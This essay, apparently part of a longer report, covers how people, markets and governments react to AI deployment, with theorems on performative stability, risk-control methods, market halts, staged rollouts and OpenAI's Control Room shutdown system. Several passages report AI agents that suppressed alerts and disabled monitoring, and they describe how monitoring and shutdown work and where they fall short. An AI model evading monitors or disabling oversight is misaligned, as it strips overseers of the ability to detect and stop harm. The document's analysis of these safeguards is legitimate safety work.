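If a government has a 60% chance of winning now, and acting would cause losses equal to 30% of the value of winning, it waits as long as it expects at least a 30% chance later. If its forecast slips from 31% to 29%, acting becomes the better choice. A small change in a forecast about AI could therefore provoke a very large response before anyone has built the system it concerns.

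The two states might prefer a deal. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that they may fail to make one because the rising state can't credibly promise not to use its advantage later. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to AI and argue that states would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival achieve dominance.

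Governments have acted early to stop or slow a rival's military technology. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, before either country had a nuclear weapon. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly to slow China's development of military AI.

Governments have also held off from attacking. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and the Soviet Union built its own instead of attacking. American officials considered a strike on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. The harm an attacker could expect is a good explanation for the difference. Iraq and Syria could do little in return, whereas a war between nuclear powers could destroy everything both sides want to protect. The inequality can't hold if $c$ is 1 or more, however large the expected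 lead. It can still hold for actions with a lower $c$, such as cyberattacks, theft of model weights and export controls, so early action against a nuclear-armed rival is more likely to take those forms.

A state also has to believe that the lead will be decisive. The best open models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed ones by only a few months in AISI's cyber tests. A gap that short gives China some reason to expect to catch up, unless AI starts to improve so quickly that a few months' lead is decisive. American politicians can strengthen the belief that China won't catch up. Both American voters and Chinese officials heard President Trump say in September that "we're leading China by a lot".

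The US and Chinese governments' public response has so far consisted mainly of talks and statements. Condon reports that in September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety. Axios reported plans for a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Within days, however, Trump ruled out "putting on brakes". When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

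These meetings are weak evidence that neither side will act early, because talks are easy to hold and successful sabotage might stay secret for years. The evidence is better that Chinese officials worry about more than losing a race. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to want limits on both countries, but it also has a reason to fear a careless rival, which could make early action more attractive.

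### When a safety case depends on other people

Many safety cases depend on institutions that the developer doesn't control. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because a government body reviews each release, only approved businesses can use the model, and the company monitors everything the model does. If the review is voluntary, a new administration could end it in a day. A court could order the company to change how it offers the model, and customers might then move to a less careful competitor. The premises of the company's argument would then no longer be true, even though the model hadn't changed.

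Local politics can also affect monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. At that rate, a company with 120 units of capacity can run 100 units of work with full monitoring. If voters who want less AI block a data centre and leave the company with 100 units, it has to cut its work to about 83 units or monitor less of it, and it might choose to monitor less.

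So far, the reactions of 2026 have changed conditions inside AI companies more than for users. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, noted that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running normally during the company's September pause. The safety case for a hospital using those services would still have held that week, but a hospital that had planned around GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to wait or test a different model.

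Reactions can also add protection. Before the break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the research it thought most dangerous. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for its more capable models. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to stop the activity if they can't rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. If the monitoring works, staff could stop a similar attack within roughly an hour of detection, and it might no longer be abrupt in the sense of happening too fast for people to correct.

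That depends on the system detecting the problem. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, though it described full safety cases as a goal the company was still working towards. Companies can drop a voluntary practice like this as quickly as they adopted it, so another company's safety case shouldn't rely on it lasting.

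Lawsuits may change how much companies reveal. California's case draws on OpenAI's reports and on what it told investigators, so other developers may publish less about their failures. But the state also objects that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents, which gives companies a reason to publish more. If developers do publish less, hospitals, banks and regulators will have fewer reports of the failures that their safety cases need to cover.

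## Safety methods that do not need a smooth response

A developer usually can't tell in advance whether markets, attackers and governments will respond smoothly to a new system, so a method that works either way would be valuable. In the strongest theoretical result of this kind, Farina and Perdomo prove that a developer can reach a form of stability under any distribution map by choosing at random among several models.

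### Stability without assumptions about people

The developer needs a no-regret method, meaning one whose average regret shrinks towards zero over the rounds. The result doesn't need a variation budget because this regret compares the learner only with the best fixed choice, which is a weak benchmark.

In each round $t$ the developer deploys a model $\theta_t$, people respond, and the developer sees one resulting data point $z_t$. After $T$ rounds it stops learning and picks one of the $T$ models at random for each new decision. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower loss on the data that the mixture produces. Let $L(a,b)$ be the average loss of model $b$ on the data that deploying model $a$ produces. Farina and Perdomo prove that, on average over the random data,

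$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta_t,\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_{b}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta_t,b) + \frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}$$

The left side is the mixture's average loss. The first term on the right is the lowest loss any single model could achieve on the same data, and the second term is the average regret.

A no-regret method works even against an opponent who picks each round's loss after seeing the learner's choice. People who react to a model are at worst such an opponent, so the $T$ models do almost as well on the observed data points as the best single model would have done. The proof then extends this result from the data points to the distributions they came from. Each $z_t$ is drawn from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$, so the sampling error for any model is zero on average, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and the errors cancel out across rounds.

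This argument does not rely on comparing data from different models, so it holds whether a small change in the model changes people's behaviour slightly or completely.

The result covers the example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher. In this example, retraining on only the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If the developer instead fits all past data using squared error, each new prediction is the average of all past outcomes.

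| Round | Prediction | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

From then on, the predictions alternate between 1/2 and a slightly higher number that gets closer to 1/2 each time. Outcomes split evenly between 0 and 1, so the best fixed prediction in hindsight is 1/2, with an average loss of 1/4. The learner's average loss is 0.275 after 100 rounds and 0.253 after 1,000.

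The learner's predictions have settled, but the outcomes still flip every round. In the school example, one year's pupils get help and graduate, and the next year's get no help and drop out. If the school always predicted 50%, which is low enough to qualify for help, every year's pupils would get help and graduate. That would double the number of graduates, but the long-run average loss would still be 1/4.

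Stability therefore doesn't limit harm. It means that no other model would have done better on the data the deployed model produced, but deploying another model would have produced different data. Farina and Perdomo mention earlier examples in which the stable solutions have the highest performative risk.

The theorem makes no assumption about people, but it does require a bounded loss and a deterministic no-regret method. Efficient methods exist for convex losses, but a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters. In their September 2026 follow-up, Farina and Perdomo give an example where the loss is shaped like an upside-down bowl and every mixture is at least 1/4 away from stability. The developer of a large AI system might still apply the theorem to a few settings on top of the model, such as a fraud detector's strictness, if the loss is convex in those settings.

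The result extends to several developers who affect one another's data. Earlier work required the square root of the sum of their squared ratios $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ to be below 1, a condition that four navigation apps with a ratio of 0.5 each would fail. The new result requires only that every developer use a no-regret method. The argument also works if people remember earlier models, as fraudsters do, but it then shows only that no single model would have done better on the data that arose.

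### Fewer deployments

Reaching stability this way can take a very long time. With gradient descent and a convex loss, the upper bound on the distance from stability after $T$ deployments shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so making it 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many deployments. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

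Their follow-up cuts the number of deployments to roughly

$$d\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $\varepsilon$ is now the distance from stability that the developer will accept. Improving from 0.01 to 0.0001 then only about doubles the number. Each deployment reveals in which direction the loss on the resulting data falls, and the method discards all the models on the other side. It then deploys a model from the middle of what is left. Once the remaining region is tiny, the developer calculates how often to use each of the models it has tried. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, with $\varepsilon$ as the sensitivity again, is at most 1, the average of those models, weighted in the same way, is itself a stable model, and the developer doesn't need to randomise.

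The method assumes a convex loss, a limit on the loss's slope, and a response rule that stays the same throughout. The last assumption is hard to meet. With ten settings and a target of 0.001, the formula gives about 70 deployments, ignoring constants. A platform that can deploy 36 times a year would need nearly two years, during which fraudsters will learn a lot and may respond differently. A model with a billion parameters would need far too many deployments to be practical. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the target is very small.

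### Limiting harm brings the assumption back

Most operators care less about stability than about keeping failures below a limit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, offer a method that does this while the operator gradually relaxes a safe setting. In their main example, a bank approves an application automatically if the predicted risk is below $1-\lambda$ and sends the rest to its staff. At $\lambda=1$ the staff review everything, so the model can't make a costly mistake. The bank then lowers $\lambda$ in steps, each time choosing the lowest value that satisfies

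$$\hat{R}(\lambda) + c + \tau\,(\lambda_{\text{old}}-\lambda) \le \alpha$$

Here $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the loss the new setting would have had on the latest data, $c$ is an allowance for sampling error, and $\alpha$ is the limit. The third term allows for applicants' reactions and grows with the size of the step. Suppose the limit is 5% and $c$ is 1%. Even with no losses in the latest data, a bank with $\tau=1$ can lower $\lambda$ only from 1 to 0.96 in its first step, and a bank with $\tau=2$ only to 0.98.

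With high probability, the true risk then stays within the limit at every step, not just at the end. This holds only if $\tau$ is at least as large as the sensitivity of the losses to the setting, which Li and colleagues say is "typically unknown". They suggest estimating that sensitivity from knowledge of the field and choosing a high enough $\tau$.

The researchers tested the method on public credit records with simulated applicants, who lowered their apparent risk by 0.3 whenever that would get them approved automatically. The sensitivity was at most 1.38, and the method kept the risk within its 30% limit when $\tau$ was above that value. The final risk also stayed within the limit at some lower values of $\tau$, including 0.5, so the condition can be stricter than necessary. However, as in other credit experiments, the researchers wrote the rule for how applicants would react.

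No value of $\tau$ is large enough if the response has a cutoff. Suppose card thieves give up once the online shop's fraud detector reaches a strictness of 0.70. If the shop starts with a very strict detector and relaxes it step by step, the thieves all come back when it goes from 0.71 to 0.69. The method never tightens a setting again, so the shop needs some other way to return to a stricter one.

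A guarantee about harm needs a limit either on how people respond or on how much damage can happen before somebody stops it. Without either limit, an untried setting could be disastrous however well the earlier ones went. Most practical methods try to limit the damage.

### Pausing a market

Stock exchanges limit the damage from a crash by halting trading. The Brady commission recommended such halts after the 1987 crash. Under current American rules, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again at 13%, except late in the day. At 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. A halt interrupts any chain of forced sales, however steeply traders would have responded. It also gives buyers time to find out whether there is any real news.

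However, traders can anticipate a halt. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that people who fear being unable to sell later will sell sooner, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China provided a possible example in January 2016, when new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached the first limit about 15 minutes after opening, and the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rules that night and blamed the magnet effect, but investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

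The evidence from outside China is mixed. American markets hit the 7% limit on four days in March 2020, and an industry review found no significant magnet effect. In Taiwan, where each share had its own daily price limits, Cho, Russell and colleagues found in 2003 that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for this near the lower limit was weak. The spacing of the limits may matter. China's two limits were only 2 percentage points apart, so a small further fall after trading resumed would trigger the second halt. The first two American limits are 6 percentage points apart.

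A trading halt also doesn't remove the reasons for selling. On 16 March 2020, the S&P 500 closed about 12% down despite the halt.

An AI developer that announces a limit may create its own magnet effect. If it promises to withdraw a model once misuse reports reach 100 a week, a criminal who sees them reach 90 has a reason to hurry. The developer could keep the limit secret, but honest customers would then find it harder to plan for a withdrawal.

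### Releasing in stages and going back

Software companies often give an update to a small share of users first, and return them to the old version if something goes wrong. Suppose a faulty update would cost €1 million a day if every user had it. If only 1% of users have it, and the company takes five days to notice the fault and one day to reverse the update, the loss is €60,000. This calculation doesn't assume a smooth response, but it depends on fast detection, reversible harm and a world that returns to its earlier state.

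Fast detection is difficult if failures are rare. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, a release stage with 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of showing no failure. The company needs about 30,000 uses to bring that chance down to 5%. Some reactions don't appear in a small stage, however long it lasts. For example, if shops start accepting AI agents only when a tenth of their competitors do, a release to 1% of shops won't reveal that reaction.

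A rollback works only if the harm is reversible, because it prevents further damage but doesn't return stolen data or revive a patient. A developer can't roll back a model after publishing its weights, because other people have copies.

Hysteresis can make a rollback fail even if the company notices the problem quickly, because restoring the old model may not restore its users' old skills and habits. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hospital where junior radiologists learn from scans that an AI system has already marked, while senior ones lose the habit of reading scans unaided. If the hospital withdraws the system after a few years, its doctors may miss more than they did before it arrived. Trivedi and colleagues warn that later patches may not undo such changes, because people come to depend on the system and organisations adapt much more slowly than developers can update a model.

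AI companies also use stages internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after public release. Containment during research is valuable because outsiders can't react to a system that hasn't reached them, but it can fail, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

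### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that keeps track of the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, raise an alert or pause the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay occurs because stored permissions take time to update, and OpenAI aims to eliminate it.

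If Control Room breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service is back. This is a sensible precaution after OpenAI's reports of agents that suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, but a fault in Control Room can also stop harmless research. By November 2026 the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company's public services have separate arrangements for shutting a model down.

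The 35 seconds start when a person or the monitoring system decides to intervene. OpenAI's targets allow up to an hour for alerting staff and stopping a serious problem, so eliminating the last 35 seconds would shorten that hour by only about 1%. The speed matters more when the monitoring system pauses a job by itself. Neither figure includes misbehaviour that the monitors fail to notice.

Control Room can stop a model from producing anything more, which is enough if the harm requires a continuing series of decisions, as the two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face did. It can't undo what the model has already done. A program an agent started on someone else's computer can keep running without the model, and a stolen password still works after the agent has stopped.

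Stopping an agent also doesn't undo other people's reactions to what it has done. Suppose an agent posts a convincing but false report that a bank is about to fail. Its developer stops it 35 seconds later, but depositors who have read the report still have a reason to withdraw their money before others do. Some reactions also end before the halt takes effect, as the 14-second burst of trading in the Flash Crash would have.

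### Testing against opponents who learn

It would be better to discover such reactions before release. Trivedi and colleagues propose what they call dynamic evaluation, in which a system faces people or other AI systems that change their strategy in response to what it does. The situations therefore depend on the system under test, whereas an ordinary test scores every system on the same fixed set.

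Suppose the online shop tests its fraud detector on last year's payments and finds that it misses 12.5% of fraud attempts. The shop then hires testers for several weeks and pays them a share of whatever they steal. They will soon switch from stolen cards to hijacked accounts, where the detector misses 80% of attempts. The shop now knows where real fraudsters are likely to go and how high the miss rate could get, but not how many fraudsters will switch. In the original example the miss rate rose to 35%, far from either test result.

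Trivedi and colleagues argue that no existing approach meets all their requirements. Tests for dangerous capabilities often include other parties, but these usually follow a script. Most red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, happens once or in batches, so the attackers don't learn from one attempt to the next. Simulated societies of AI agents adapt, but perhaps not as real people would. Developers can reuse records of how people behaved with an earlier system, but those people may behave differently with a new one.

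The designers of a dynamic test also have to decide how many levels deep the opponents should reason about the system's reasoning about them, since the levels could go on forever. They also have to make scores comparable. If the second model faces more skilled testers than the first did, a worse score doesn't show that the model is worse.

Even a good dynamic test leaves out some of the most important reactions. A few hundred testers can't start a bank run, pass a law or change what millions of people expect. These tests therefore seem most useful for predicting what fraudsters and hackers will do, because a small team can imitate their methods, and least useful for predicting markets and politics.

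### What caution costs

All these methods have drawbacks. Li and colleagues found that a larger allowance for people's reactions led to smaller steps and a longer adjustment. Sometimes their method can guarantee safety only at the original setting, and then the bank's staff keep reviewing every application. A company that slows down may also fall behind its competitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic saw no need to do so.

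Releasing a system gradually can lead to deaths that an immediate release would have prevented. Suppose a diagnostic system would prevent 10 deaths a week if a whole country used it. The health service starts with 1% of patients and doubles the share every four weeks, so everybody has access after 28 weeks. In that time the system prevents about 50 deaths, whereas an immediate release would have prevented 280. Suppose also that an immediate release might expose a hidden flaw that would kill 1,000 people, and that a gradual release would avoid nearly all of those deaths. The gradual release then saves lives on balance only if the chance of such a flaw is above about 23%. If the flaw would kill 100,000 people, that threshold falls to about 0.23%.

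The best argument against planning for the worst case everywhere is that no test can rule out every conceivable reaction. A regulator who required one to do so would block dangerous systems but also useful ones, including some that are safer than what they would replace. Keeping the old system also carries risk, because attackers and competitors keep changing whether or not a company releases anything.

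Trivedi and colleagues answer a related objection, that developers should wait for evidence of serious failures before changing course. They cite the Collingridge dilemma. By the time a technology's harm is undeniable, people depend on the technology and the harm is hard to correct. This is a good argument where a reaction would be hard to reverse, as with the radiologists, but a weak one for a shop that wants to try a slightly different strictness and can change it back the next morning.

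Some worst-case protections take away little of a system's usefulness, particularly those that limit what it can do instead of predicting how people will respond. If an AI shopping agent can spend at most €500 of a customer's money a day, it can't lose more than that in a day, whatever shops and fraudsters do. With 100,000 customers, the total could still reach €50 million in a day if every agent failed at once, so the company would also need a cap on their combined spending. That cap would block some ordinary purchases, but only on the busiest days.
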